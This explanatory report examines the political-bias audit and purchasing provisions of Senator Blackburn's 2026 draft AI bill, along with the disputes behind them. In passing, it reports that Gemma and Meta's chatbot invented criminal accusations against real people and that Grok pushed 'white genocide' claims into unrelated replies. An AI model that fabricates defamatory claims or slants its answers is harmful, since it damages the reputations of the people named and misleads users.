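# The political bias and "woke AI" provisions of Senator Blackburn's 2026 draft AI bill

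## The draft bill and where its provisions on political bias came from

The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act is a proposed federal law on artificial intelligence that Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, released on 18 March 2026. It is a discussion draft, which a lawmaker circulates for comment before formally introducing a bill, and it has no legal force. The "TRUMP" in its name stands for "The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance". Two of the draft's 17 titles, the main divisions of a long bill, concern political bias. Title VIII would require outside audits of "high-risk" AI systems for political discrimination. Title XVI would limit which large language models (LLMs) federal agencies may buy. LLMs are AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, that are trained on large amounts of text and write answers to users' prompts.

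Most of the draft's 291 pages deal with subjects other than political bias. The law firm Latham & Watkins called it the most comprehensive federal AI legislation proposed in the United States, and much of it came from other senators. Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026) traced several provisions to existing bills from both parties, including Lindsey Graham's plan to end Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields websites from liability for what their users post; Josh Hawley's ban on AI companion chatbots for children; and Chris Coons's bill on digital replicas of people's voices and faces. Blackburn said she wanted to replace differing state laws with a single federal rulebook, as President Trump had called for in a December 2025 executive order. On the day of the release, she told a Senate hearing that "the president asked me to take a shot at drafting this"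 as a starting point for discussion. Asked about the draft, a White House spokesperson mentioned productive conversations with legislators but did not directly address her proposal. Two days later, the administration published its own legislative framework.

*Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2026) groups most of the draft bill's provisions by whom they would protect: children, creators, conservatives and communities, or the "4 Cs". The audits and the purchasing limits are the only two entries under "conservatives". The audits would apply to private companies whether or not they do business with the government, while the purchasing limits would bind agencies and affect companies only as sellers to them.

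### The false accusations behind the complaint

The first of those two entries is a promise to combat a "consistent pattern of bias against conservative figures". Blackburn had used the same words five months earlier in a quarrel with Google.

On 29 October 2025 the Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing on government pressure on technology companies to silence Americans. At the hearing, Blackburn brought up Gemma, a Google language model that developers can download and run themselves. She told the committee that Gemma had made up a story in which the conservative activist Robby Starbuck was accused of child rape and she had publicly defended him. Markham Erickson, a Google vice president, replied that "hallucinations" (fluent but invented output) were a known issue and that the company was working hard to reduce them.

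The next day Blackburn (2025) wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, with a second example. When asked "Has Marsha Blackburn been accused of rape?", Gemma had described a 1987 campaign for the Tennessee Senate and a state trooper who accused her of non-consensual acts, with links to news articles. No such accusation existed, her campaign took place in 1998, and the links led to error pages or unrelated stories.

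Blackburn then made a broader charge, writing that conservative leaders, candidates and commentators are "disproportionately targeted by false or disparaging content". She said it made no difference whether Google intended this or slanted training data caused it. She asked what the company had done to find and remove political bias in Gemma, gave it a week to answer, and ended the letter with a demand: "Shut it down until you can control it."

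Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its platform for developers, after Blackburn's letter, as eWeek reported in *Google Pulls Gemma AI After Senator Blackburn Alleges Defamation* (2025). The removal came less than a week after she first raised the complaint at a hearing about officials pressuring technology companies.

That did not satisfy Blackburn. By her account in *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire* (Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, 2025), Google replied in writing that hallucinations are unavoidable in all large language models, that taking Gemma out of AI Studio was enough, and that a model for developers differs from a consumer product. She answered that developers had already copied Gemma into hundreds of other applications, and pointed out that Gemini, Google's flagship model, did not invent crimes when given the same question about her. She took this as proof that the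 harm came from Google's choices about design and release. Gemini's response is decent evidence that better safeguards were available, but it fits less well with the charge of political bias, since a company trying to smear a senator would be unlikely to spare her in its best-known product.

Starbuck's own disputes began earlier, in August 2024, when an X user posted outputs from Meta's chatbot that falsely placed him at the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021 and linked him to the QAnon conspiracy theory. He sued Meta in Delaware in April 2025, and they settled that August. Under the settlement, he became a consultant to Meta on political bias and hallucinations, Fox Business reported in *Robby Starbuck, Meta settle lawsuit over AI chatbot defamation claim*. In a joint statement, the two sides said Meta had made "tremendous strides" in improving accuracy and reducing bias since he first engaged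 with the company.

Starbuck sued Google for $15 million on 22 October 2025, a week before the Senate hearing. PPC Land quoted a Google spokesperson as replying that the claims mostly concerned hallucinations in Bard, the forerunner of Gemini, "that we addressed in 2023". Bard had tied Starbuck to a white supremacist that year, and he had complained publicly. But the lawsuit is based on 22 later outputs, all dating from 14 August to 17 October 2025, which the judge, Meghan Adams (2026), lists in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*. They include false accusations of sexual assault, an invented criminal record and a shooting that never happened. Google does not contend that any of them is true. Brittain (2025) reported in *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit* that the company instead argued that Starbuck had deliberately misused its tools to make them hallucinate,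 and that he had not named anyone the outputs had misled.

Adams refused to dismiss the suit on 24 July 2026, but she wrote that she was not agreeing with the allegations. At this stage a Delaware judge takes the facts in the complaint as true and asks only whether the plaintiff could possibly win. As evidence of a political motive, Starbuck alleges that Google's AI admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" meant to damage people with whom Google's executives disagree politically. Google answered that manipulative prompting had produced the admission. The AI also supposedly admitted that it had given false statements about Starbuck to 2,843,917 users, and Google objected that he could not describe a chatbot as a habitual fabricator and then rely on its word. Adams called the theory of engineered bias "sensational" and left it for the evidence-gathering phase. Such an admission is very weak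 evidence of how Google builds its models, because a language model can make up claims about its own design just as it can about Starbuck's criminal record, and a leading question can draw out almost anything.

### False statements and political slant

All of this concerns falsehoods about particular people, which don't by themselves show a political slant. Anyone can check a single invented conviction against court records, and defamation law exists to deal with such falsehoods. A slant is a tendency across many answers, so finding one requires a comparison, such as whether Gemma invents crimes for Republican senators more often than for Democratic ones when the question is the same. In her letter, Blackburn names two victims, herself and Starbuck, but makes no such comparison. There may well be a disparity, but two cases that both involve conservatives are not enough to show it.

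The background to the Starbuck story offers better evidence for Blackburn's wider point. Meta wrote in April 2025 that all leading language models "historically have leaned left when it comes to debated political and social topics", and attributed this to the kinds of training data available on the internet. Meta had a motive to say so, because it was trying to repair its standing with conservatives at the time, but the remark does concern political slant. Fox Business gives another example of slant, in which ChatGPT at one point refused requests to praise Donald Trump while accepting requests to praise Joe Biden or Kamala Harris. The complaint there is that the model treated similar requests differently, not that it said anything false about anyone.

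The distinction matters for the draft because Title VIII is about discrimination. A model that generated slanderous claims about senators of both parties at the same rate would presumably pass an audit for political discrimination, but that would not help Blackburn. Her own injury seems closer to the subject of Title VII, on product liability, which according to Roll Call would allow lawsuits over AI systems for harms that include mental anguish.

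### From the December outline to the March text

Senator Marsha Blackburn first set out the plan on 19 December 2025, without legislative text. Her office's announcement, *Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), already included the four Cs and the phrase from the Google letter, but it blamed "Big Tech and AI systems" rather than "Google's AI systems". In March the wording was narrowed to "AI systems".

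The accompanying outline from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, had 26 sections. Section 11 called for regular bias evaluations of high-risk AI systems. It also called for AI ethics training at federal agencies and at companies above a size that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, would set. Its examples of high-risk uses were education, employment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. A general chatbot answering a question about a senator does not clearly fit any of these examples, although the original complaint was about chatbots.

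By March the evaluations had become third-party audits. The December outline referred to discrimination based on "protected characteristics, including political affiliation", while the March summary mentioned only political affiliation. The draft's text is slightly broader than its summary, and Tech Policy Press quotes it as covering "viewpoint discrimination or discrimination based on political affiliation". Blackburn's April opinion article, *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence*, which her office published, still used the December wording to describe the audits.

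The purchasing limits in Title XVI have no counterpart in the December outline. The title would write into statute Trump's July 2025 executive order against "woke AI" in the federal government.

Other parts of the package changed as much or more between December and March. Blackburn first proposed amending Section 230, then proposed ending it two years after the bill's enactment. The March summary from her office, *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, no longer includes a fund for veterans' and workers' housing or a set of rules for the largest online platforms. It describes the audits and the purchasing limits in one sentence each, which may be why so many descriptions of the two provisions are less precise than the bill's text.

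### Supporters and critics

Among the draft's backers, the Article III Project, a conservative legal group founded by former Senate lawyer Mike Davis, emphasized the audits most, praising them as a way to stop a "well-documented pattern of silencing conservatives". Daniel Cochrane and Michael Toscano, fellows at the Institute for Family Studies, took a similar position in the institute's *Four 'C'heers for the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*, writing that Title VIII requires audits of AI systems "to identify ideological bias and censorship". Their description overstates Title VIII's reach because it omits the restriction to high-risk systems.

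Davis and Cochrane were unusual among the draft's supporters in caring much about these provisions, and almost alone in giving the silencing of conservatives as a reason to back it. *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (2026), published by Senator Marsha Blackburn's office in April, lists more than twenty supporters, many with statements attached. Record labels, songwriters and publishers wrote about copyright, parents' groups about children, and AI safety groups about testing advanced models.

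Several of the sharpest critics favour light regulation, and they too mostly objected to other parts of the bill. In *TPA Urges National AI Standard Without Red Tape* (2026), the Taxpayers Protection Alliance objected to an "onerous red-tape-heavy model" at odds with Trump's own policy, and singled out the end of Section 230 and the child safety rules. *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026), a review of the draft by the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, concentrated on model testing, copyright and liability. In *Blackburn's Discussion Draft Is Not a Serious Starting Point*, a statement for the Center for Data Innovation, Omaar (2026) dismissed the whole draft as "a mood board for a set of long-standing grievances with Big Tech".

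The objection most relevant to the audits came from the libertarian magazine Reason and predates the draft. Brown (2025), in *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is Every Bit As Bad*, warned that bias evaluations could push AI systems toward a pro-conservative slant, because political appointees would decide what counts as bias and developers would adjust their products to please them. Brown was working from the December outline and presumed that federal agencies would conduct the audits. The March draft gives that job to outside auditors, which removes the most direct route to the slant Brown feared, but the underlying concern remains because someone still has to decide what an auditor should count as bias.

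### Rival drafts

Unlike Blackburn's draft, other federal proposals of 2026 focused on the government as the likely threat to free speech in AI. The White House framework of 20 March recommended that Congress stop the government from coercing AI providers "to ban, compel, or alter content based on partisan or ideological agendas", a passage that the Foundation for American Innovation quoted against Blackburn.

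In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It also provides for independent audits, but these cover catastrophic risk from the most advanced models. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Obernolte's office lists no audit for political bias and no political test for government purchases. The draft's one free-speech provision, section 141, would require the Secretary of Commerce to study how the government encourages or pressures AI companies to moderate content or limit expression, and to recommend ways for individuals to seek redress.

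The JAWBONE Act, which Senator Wyden's office posted the same month, goes further and would let people sue over that kind of pressure. Its opening findings describe providers of "speech-enabling artificial intelligence systems" as having a right to independent editorial judgement. That right is hard to reconcile with a yearly audit of the viewpoints in a company's product, and the same disagreement becomes a constitutional one once courts are involved.

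### Where the draft stands in December 2026

Roll Call reported on 19 March that Blackburn had not introduced the bill and that no committee had received it. Her office was still calling it a discussion draft on 22 April, and no numbered bill appears to have followed. The draft contains the words "introduced the following bill", and Davis's statement of support also described it as introduced, but neither shows that it was. Senate drafters put that phrase at the head of a bill in advance, and it also appears in the copy of the JAWBONE Act on Wyden's site, with a blank for the committee's name. In September, CBS News reported in *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* that some House Democrats were asking the Speaker to delay a recess until lawmakers passed some form of AI safeguards.

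Blackburn won the election for governor of Tennessee in November and will have to resign from the Senate to take office, as the Associated Press noted in *Republican Marsha Blackburn wins election for governor in Tennessee* (2026). The 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed will lapse then. The draft was never introduced, so it has no formal status to lose or carry over. Another member would have to take up the text and introduce it in the new Congress.

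Some parts are better placed for that than others. The child safety, copyright and Section 230 titles draw on bills whose sponsors can reintroduce them separately. The purchasing limits copy an executive order that does not need Congress to operate. Roll Call names no earlier bill behind the political audits, though it reports whose bills the other pieces came from, so Title VIII may depend on a new sponsor more than almost anything else in the package.

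## Who must be audited each year and what the audit requires

Title VIII of the U.S. Senate's draft, *The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence by Eliminating Regulatory Interstate*, has one section, 801, which runs about four pages. Companies would have to send their audit results to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), but the section does not ban any output or require companies to fix what the auditors find.

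### The duties

Under the main requirement, "each provider" of a high-risk system must have it audited once a year by an independent third party "to detect any viewpoint discrimination or discrimination based on political affiliation". The provider chooses the auditor and would presumably pay for the audit.

The provider must give the auditor all relevant information that it holds or controls and access to all relevant networks and systems. It must also disclose every relevant fact without misrepresenting any. For a language model, that would plausibly include the training data and the system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before the user's first message). Section 801 has no exception for trade secrets. Title XVI is less demanding for companies that sell to the government, since its guidance must, when practicable, avoid requiring them to disclose model weights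 (the learned numbers that make up a model).

The one possible exception is a rule in the privacy clause that nothing in the audit provisions requires disclosing information that will lead to "material vulnerabilities" for users' privacy or the system's security, or that creates a significant risk of breaking another law. A company could cite this rule to keep model weights or user logs from its own auditor. The auditor could answer that the rule appears next to a sentence about reports and was meant to limit only reports. The draft assigns nobody to settle such a dispute.

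The provider must send the FTC a report on the results within 180 days of finishing each audit. The provider writes this report itself and does not have to attach the auditor's version. Section 801 requires only that the report cover "the results" and that any user data be aggregated and stripped of identifying details. The ban on misrepresenting facts appears only among the duties owed to the auditor, but a general federal law already punishes false statements to the government. A company that finished an audit in December could wait until June to report, when it might already have replaced the model.

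### Detection without a ban

A company can violate Title VIII by skipping the audit, obstructing the auditor, failing to report or neglecting the staff training described below, but not by having a biased system. Although the title is headed "Bias mitigation and equity", section 801 does not require companies to mitigate bias. If an auditor found that a hiring tool marked down applicants who had volunteered for Republican campaigns, the company could report the finding on time, leave the tool unchanged and still comply with Title VIII, although it might have trouble under other laws.

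Senator Marsha Blackburn's descriptions of the audit requirement differ from the bill's text. Her office's March press release describes "third-party audits to prevent discrimination", where the text has "detect", and omits the restriction to high-risk systems. In an April article published by her office, she wrote that the bill would "ensure that AI platforms promote viewpoint diversity", but section 801 would not require any provider to do so. Latham & Watkins' *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026) correctly describes yearly audits of high-risk systems "to detect" discrimination.

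Blaze Media's *The AI backlash is going viral* (2026) makes much stronger claims about the bill than Blackburn does. It says the bill bans AI companies from "injecting woke ideologies into their large language models", forbids chatbots from expressing bias against conservative ideas, and requires third-party audits to verify compliance. Section 801 contains no such ban, and the words "woke" and "conservative" do not appear in it. Its wording would apply equally to a tool that marked down progressives and one that marked down conservatives.

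The article seems to have combined Title VIII with the purchasing limits in Title XVI, which do give "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as an example of ideological dogma. But those limits don't depend on third-party audits, and a company whose model failed to meet them could still sell it to anyone except federal agencies. Blaze Media has a stronger case when it complains that the bill is too vague about the biases and discrimination it targets.

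Audits might still change how companies behave. A company that expects to file an unflattering report with the FTC has a reason to adjust its model first, and the strength of that reason depends on what the FTC could do with the report. But the company would not break any rule in Title VIII by leaving its model unchanged.

### What makes a system high-risk

Section 801(d) defines a high-risk system as one that, "due to its deployment context", poses a significant risk to health, safety, rights or economic security. It keeps the four examples from the December outline (education, employment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure) and ends with the words "as determined by the Federal Trade Commission".

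"Deployment context" means that whether a system is high-risk depends on how people use it, not on its size or capability. The same language model could be high-risk in hiring software but not in a recipe app. Title VI, which covers the testing of advanced AI, instead uses a threshold of computing power, which the law firm Fox Rothschild gives as more than 10²⁶ operations in training. The phrase "deployment context" was not in the December outline from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, which covered systems that "could pose significant risks". The March text is somewhat narrower because a system has to pose the risk, and has to do so because of where people use it.

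Nearly everything else is up to the FTC. The draft does not define "significant". The four fields are examples, so the FTC could add banking or housing, or decide that many systems used in schools or workplaces pose no significant risk. The draft also doesn't specify whether the FTC should publish a list, write a general rule or decide case by case. Section 101 requires the FTC to make rules on minimum safeguards for chatbots, but section 801 doesn't require it to make rules about high-risk systems or set a deadline for deciding which systems count.

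This matters because the Act would take effect 180 days after it became law, whether or not the FTC was ready. On the most natural reading, no system is high-risk until the FTC has determined that it is, so if the FTC did nothing, no company would have to be audited. On another reading, companies would have to judge for themselves whether their systems were high-risk once the Act took effect, and the FTC could later decide they were wrong. The EU avoids this problem in its Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms that also requires yearly audits. According to a summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, regulators first designate a service as a very large platform or search engine. The audit obligation starts four months later, and the first audit must be complete within a year of that date.

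The dangers that make a system high-risk need not involve politics, but auditors check only for political bias. Software that balances the load on an electricity grid could easily count as high-risk, because a failure would endanger people and the grid is critical infrastructure. Its owner would then have to pay every year for a check on whether the software discriminates by viewpoint, while a chatbot that discusses elections with millions of people might not need an audit.

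### A résumé screener, a school tutor and a chatbot

Software that ranks job applicants is the easiest case for designation. Employment is one of the four named fields, and a bad ranking can deprive someone of a livelihood, which is a risk to economic security however the term is read. Such software could also discriminate politically, since résumés often mention campaign work, student societies or jobs at advocacy groups. If the FTC designated any systems, it would probably start with tools like this. But it would still have to designate them, and it could exempt simple products, such as one that only checks whether an applicant holds a required licence.

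A school tutoring tool is less certain to be covered, even though education is on the list, because the definition covers significant risks in education rather than everything schools use. A program that drills children in fractions poses little risk to anyone's rights. The case for covering one that grades essays or recommends pupils for advanced classes is much stronger, because it can affect their prospects. A history or civics tutor is the hardest case. It has more scope for political slant than the other two, but the FTC would have to conclude that slanted teaching threatens pupils' "rights" or one of the other three listed interests, and it could reasonably decide either way.

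General-purpose chatbots fit worst because they have no single deployment context. The same product writes poems, explains tax forms and answers questions about senators. Section 2 of the U.S. Senate draft defines an "artificial intelligence chatbot", and Title I places a duty of care on every developer of one. Title VIII does not use the term, which suggests that its drafters did not mean to cover chatbots automatically.

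The FTC could still argue that chatbots are high-risk on health or safety grounds, since people ask them about symptoms and medicines, and Title I rests on the assumption that chatbots can harm their users. The company's lawyers would reply that "deployment context" must refer to a particular use, or else the phrase excludes nothing. It would be even harder to include a false accusation like the one against Blackburn, because reputation is not among the four interests in the high-risk definition, although Title VII, on product liability, counts "reputational injury" as a harm. Gemma may be the least likely to qualify, since its context depends on whoever downloads it.

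### Providers and covered entities

The draft does not define "provider". It defines "developer" and "deployer", but only for Title VII. There, a developer is someone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI product, and a deployer is someone who uses or operates one for themselves or others. Either could be a provider in the ordinary sense.

If a vendor builds a résumé screener on another company's language model and sells it to a thousand employers, "provider" most naturally means the vendor. But the model's developer also provides part of the system, and the employers' use of it is what makes it high-risk. If each employer counted as a provider, one product could need a thousand audits a year, and most employers would have little to show an auditor because the vendor would hold the code and data.

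Section 801 makes no allowance for a provider's size, so a startup with five employees would need the same yearly audit as Google. Other parts of the draft do make allowances for small companies. Title II, for example, which requires reports on jobs lost to AI, directs the Labor Department to keep the burden on private firms proportionate to their size and capacity.

Unlike the audit requirement, the yearly ethics training requirement has a size threshold. It applies to "covered entities", meaning any person or organization, including a federal agency, that develops, deploys or operates AI and meets at least one threshold set by the FTC. The draft gives annual revenue above $500 million and processing the data of more than a million people a year as examples of thresholds. Each covered entity must train "all personnel" in the ethics of developing, using and deploying high-risk systems, using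 a standard curriculum that the FTC must write. The draft does not require the curriculum to cover political bias.

An organization may have to provide the training but not commission an audit, or the reverse. If the FTC adopted the suggested revenue figure, a supermarket chain that used AI to forecast demand for milk would have to train every cashier in the ethics of high-risk AI each year, even if it had no high-risk system and needed no audit. The five-person startup would need an audit but might not have to provide the training, unless it handled enough applicants to pass the data threshold. Fox Rothschild explains this difference correctly, although the opening list in its overview describes the audit as a requirement "for AI products" in general.

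### What an auditor means by reasonable assurance

The audit must provide "a reasonable level of assurance", a technical term in auditing. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board distinguishes between reasonable and limited assurance in ISAE 3000, its standard for checking claims outside a company's historical accounts. According to the accounting firm MHA, an auditor giving reasonable assurance gathers enough evidence to make the risk of a material misstatement acceptably low. Limited assurance takes less work and supports a weaker conclusion, usually that the auditor saw nothing to suggest a problem.

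The EU also uses the term "reasonable assurance" in its platform audits. Its detailed rules, published on EUR-Lex, describe it as "high, but not absolute" confidence that the auditor has not missed any omissions, misrepresentations or errors. In its explanation of the rules, the European Commission presents this level as a way to secure the most rigorous and thorough analysis. The Commission also specifies what a platform must give the auditor at the start, before the auditor has designed any tests. Section 801 requires providers to share everything relevant but sets no timetable.

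Blackburn's draft requires reasonable assurance, which a quick check can't provide. But an audit can meet that standard and still miss something, so the instruction to detect "any" discrimination can't mean that the auditor guarantees to find all of it.

The larger difficulty is that Title VIII contains no rule against bias that a provider could comply with, and no criteria for recognizing bias. An EU auditor, by contrast, gives an opinion on whether a platform has complied with particular obligations in the Digital Services Act. Under the assurance standard ISAE 3000, an auditor needs suitable criteria, meaning benchmarks against which to judge the subject. Guidance on sustainability reports from South Africa's audit regulator, the IRBA, treats suitable criteria as a precondition for accepting the work.

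An auditor who took the standard seriously would therefore have to either turn the job down or agree on criteria with the client, who has an obvious interest in lenient ones. Reasonable assurance requires a high level of confidence but doesn't specify the criteria, so two auditors could examine the same résumé screener, use different criteria and reach opposite conclusions, each with reasonable assurance.

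### The model that section 801 follows, and what it leaves out

Much of section 801 appears to come from section 415, in the draft's Kids Online Safety title. Section 415 would require large social platforms to publish a yearly report on risks to minors, based on an independent audit with the same "reasonable level of assurance". The cooperation and privacy clauses are almost word for word the same. The definition of "de-identified" data is also copied, and it depends on whether someone could link the data to a person's device, which makes more sense for a social network than for résumés.

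But the drafters left out most of the parts of section 415 that give an auditor guidance and the public a result.

| | Section 415: children's safety | Section 801: political bias |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs an audit | Platforms for user-generated content averaging over 10 million monthly US users | Every provider of a high-risk system |
| What the report covers | A detailed list, including parental tools, design features and the handling of complaints | The results of the audit |
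| What the auditor must do | Consult parents and youth experts, study minors' experiences and review research | No particular steps |
| Help with methods | FTC guidance for platforms and auditors; a council to recommend audit standards | None |
| Response to findings | The report describes any remedies and progress on earlier ones | None |
| Who sees the report | The public, on a website | The FTC |

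The missing testing standard is probably the most serious gap, because political bias is harder to define than most of the matters on the children's list. An auditor can simply count how many complaints a platform answered on time, but needs a definition of fairness to judge whether an AI tutor treats two views of the New Deal fairly. Section 801 creates no body like the council in the Kids Online Safety title to develop that definition. It also sets no threshold for discrimination, so an auditor who found a tiny difference in how a system treated Republicans and Democrats, perhaps one that arose by chance, would have no basis for deciding whether it counted.

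The U.S. Senate draft sets no qualifications for auditors. Section 801 calls for an "independent" third party but doesn't define independence, so a firm that also earned consulting fees from the provider might qualify, as might one that had never tested an AI system. Section 415 has the same weakness. The EU's rules are stricter, requiring platforms to choose auditors who meet requirements on independence, expertise and ethics, according to the summary on EUR-Lex.

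The lack of a publication requirement looks deliberate. Section 415 refers to "public reports" and requires platforms to post them where people can easily find them. The matching privacy clause in section 801 refers only to "any report" and omits the posting requirement. Outsiders could request copies from the FTC under the Freedom of Information Act, but that law lets agencies withhold confidential business information, and companies would surely invoke that exemption. Title IX expressly exempts confidential material that companies volunteer to a federal AI standards centre. Section 801 has no such exemption for audit reports, so the FTC and the courts would have to decide how much of each report the public could read.

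## What the draft means by political bias

Under Section 801 of the U.S. Senate draft, auditors would look for "viewpoint discrimination" and "discrimination based on political affiliation". The section defines high-risk systems and "de-identified" data but neither of these terms, and the draft's four general definitions don't cover them either. Auditors would have to work out for themselves what counts as bias.

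Section 801 also doesn't specify whether the victim of the discrimination is the person using the system, a person the system assesses, or anyone who holds a disfavoured opinion.

### What the phrases mean in existing law

The term "viewpoint discrimination" comes from First Amendment law. A city that bans all political rallies from a park is restricting speech by subject. If it allows rallies against abortion but not for abortion rights, it is discriminating by viewpoint, which courts almost never permit. In *Rosenberger v. University of Virginia* (1995), the Supreme Court ruled that a public university had discriminated by viewpoint when it paid to print student publications but refused to pay for one with a Christian outlook.

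That rule binds only governments, so a private newspaper may print only conservative columnists, and a company may build a chatbot with opinions. Section 412 of the draft, on children's safety, follows the usual legal sense by barring government bodies from enforcing its duty of care on the basis of "the viewpoint of users". Section 801 applies the phrase to private companies. First Amendment cases are of limited help there because they mostly concern what an official does to other people's speech, whereas a chatbot mostly produces its own answers.

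The word "viewpoint" is also very broad. Section 801 doesn't limit it to political viewpoints, so opinions about vaccines or the age of the Earth could count. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, pointed to the litigation over Florida and Texas laws on social media moderation as evidence that the category covers more than many people expect. Cato also warned that the audits could push a chatbot designed for a Jewish audience to provide anti-Semitic content. That overstates Title VIII, which doesn't require anyone to change a system, and such a chatbot might not be high-risk anyway.

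"Political affiliation" is narrower and has a longer history in discrimination law. Federal civil service law forbids officials to discriminate against employees and applicants because of their political affiliation. In *Mastriano v. Federal Aviation Administration* (1983), a federal appeals court read a related phrase, "partisan political reasons", to mean affiliation with a party or candidate. Some local laws also protect employees of private companies. The District of Columbia defines political affiliation as belonging to or endorsing a political party. Seattle instead protects "political ideology", which includes beliefs about government that no party holds.

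The choice between these definitions would affect audits. For example, a résumé screener might mark down an applicant who worked for a gun-rights group but never joined or endorsed a party. The District's definition of political affiliation wouldn't cover this, but Seattle's broader term probably would. Under section 801, the auditor would have to report it as "viewpoint discrimination."

### Three kinds of bias an auditor could look for

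The two phrases could cover unequal service, unequal judgement or slanted answers.

Unequal service means that a system treats some users worse because of their politics. For example, a tutoring program that remembers earlier conversations might start giving a pupil less helpful algebra hints than it gives her classmates after she mentions going to a campaign rally with her parents. An auditor would test for this by asking the same algebra questions from accounts that differ only in the remark about the rally.

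Unequal judgement means that a system assesses or describes people differently because of their politics, whether or not those people ever use it. For example, police software might rate a planned gun-rights march as more dangerous than a gun-control march of the same size whose organizers have an equally peaceful record. The auditor would swap the causes and see whether the scores changed. This category also includes Blackburn's complaint about Gemma, if the model does invent crimes for conservatives more often than for progressives.

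Slanted answers lean one way on contested questions, whoever is asking. If asked whether voters should have to show photo ID, an AI civics tutor might develop four arguments against it and mention one weak argument for it. To test for slant, the auditor would need a set of contested questions and a standard for a balanced answer, and people with different politics would probably disagree about both.

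A system can do well on one of these and badly on another. An AI tutor that gives every pupil the same one-sided lesson on voter ID has slanted answers but provides equal service. One that praises voter ID to conservatives and attacks it to progressives might look balanced on average, but it gives pupils different lessons because of their politics.

### Which reading fits best

The text fits unequal judgement and unequal service better than slanted answers. "Discrimination based on political affiliation" requires someone who has an affiliation, and an essay on voter ID has none. "Viewpoint discrimination" could more easily cover slanted answers, because in everyday English a tutor that argues well for one view and badly for another discriminates between viewpoints. But even if the phrase doesn't cover slant, it still adds protection for people who hold opinions but belong to no party, like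 the gun-rights worker.

The audit applies only to high-risk systems, which favours reading political bias as unequal judgement. Employers and police use software to assess people, and a biased assessment can cost someone a job or lead to a police visit. Smith, Gambrell & Russell's *The White House’s National AI Legislative Framework*, a law firm's alert for employers, applies the audit to tools for hiring, promotion, scheduling and monitoring workers. It also attributes the provision to a Republican priority of guarding against "ideological bias in AI systems", which sounds more like slant. A scheduling tool doesn't express an ideology, but it could give worse shifts to employees who wear campaign badges.

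Blackburn's own statements suggest different kinds of bias. The March U.S. Senate summary refers to bias against "conservative figures", which suggests unequal judgement of well-known people. In January she told The Washington Times (2026) that "the chatbots and AI, they're biased against conservatives", which could mean any of the three kinds of bias. Her April article, published by her office, promised "viewpoint diversity", which is a remedy for slanted answers. Mike Davis's remark about "silencing conservatives", in the Article III Project's *A3P Statement on the Introduction of the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*, best fits unequal service, since a company silences people by refusing or restricting them as users.

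Section 801 seems most naturally to describe unequal judgement, though much of the campaign for it concerns slant. A cautious auditor, told to detect "any" discrimination, might well test for all three, but one who wanted to finish quickly could test only for the easiest and still claim to have followed the text.

None of these readings favours conservatives over progressives. Even the bill's long title, its statement of purpose, lists children, creators and communities but replaces the fourth "C", conservatives, with "stop censorship". An audit could therefore expose a bias that Blackburn's allies would rather not discuss. Molloy (2026), in *The Right’s “Liberal Bias” Con Is Alive and Well*, summarized Vice President JD Vance's message about the people building AI, in a speech on 1 December 2026, as a warning that they will push their politics into every answer. Molloy replied that Vance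 seemed to exempt "the one guy who's been caught doing it", apparently Elon Musk. In May 2025 Musk's chatbot Grok repeatedly brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, and his company xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the system prompt. If Grok were a high-risk system and slanted answers counted as political bias, that episode would belong in an audit report.

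### What the March text dropped

The December U.S. Senate outline used the term "protected characteristics", which in American law usually means categories such as race, sex, religion and disability. The outline added politics to that list, and the March text keeps only politics.

Under the March text, an auditor could find no political discrimination in a hiring tool that rejected qualified women and give it a clean report, but the employer would still be breaking the law. As Smith, Gambrell & Russell explain, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act (not the draft's own Title VII) still prohibits employment discrimination by race, sex and national origin, and a political audit does not protect an employer against such a claim. The Act does not protect political affiliation or viewpoint, and Blackburn's draft would not change that, so in much of the country a company whose screener disfavours Republicans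 might have no legal duty to fix it.

The change also made the auditor's job harder, because it removed the categories with the most settled meaning and kept the least settled ones. Courts and regulators have spent decades deciding what race and sex discrimination in hiring looks like. Many employers already record the race and sex of their staff, but few record how their staff vote.

Civil rights law has had to decide whether discrimination requires different treatment or only a different result. American graduates lean Democratic, so a screener that prefers applicants with degrees will tend to rank Democrats higher, even if it ignores politics. The words "based on" suggest that this wouldn't count as discrimination, because the tool is selecting for education. Trump's administration would probably agree, since he told federal agencies in April 2025 to scale back enforcement against practices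 that are neutral on their face but have unequal effects. Section 801 doesn't settle which test applies, and the two could produce opposite findings about the same screener.

Blackburn's April article kept the December wording, which made the audits sound broader than the draft's text supports. She may simply have reused old copy.

### The complaint that the terms are too vague

Some of the complaints about vagueness come from the right. Blaze Media, which likes the audits, wanted the bill to spell out the biases it targets, fearing that companies could otherwise escape through "a loophole for the left to exploit". The New American, a magazine much more hostile to the draft, argued in *Trump, Blackburn Push to Federalize AI Control* that neutrality is "not self-executing" and will reflect the priorities of whichever administration defines and enforces it.

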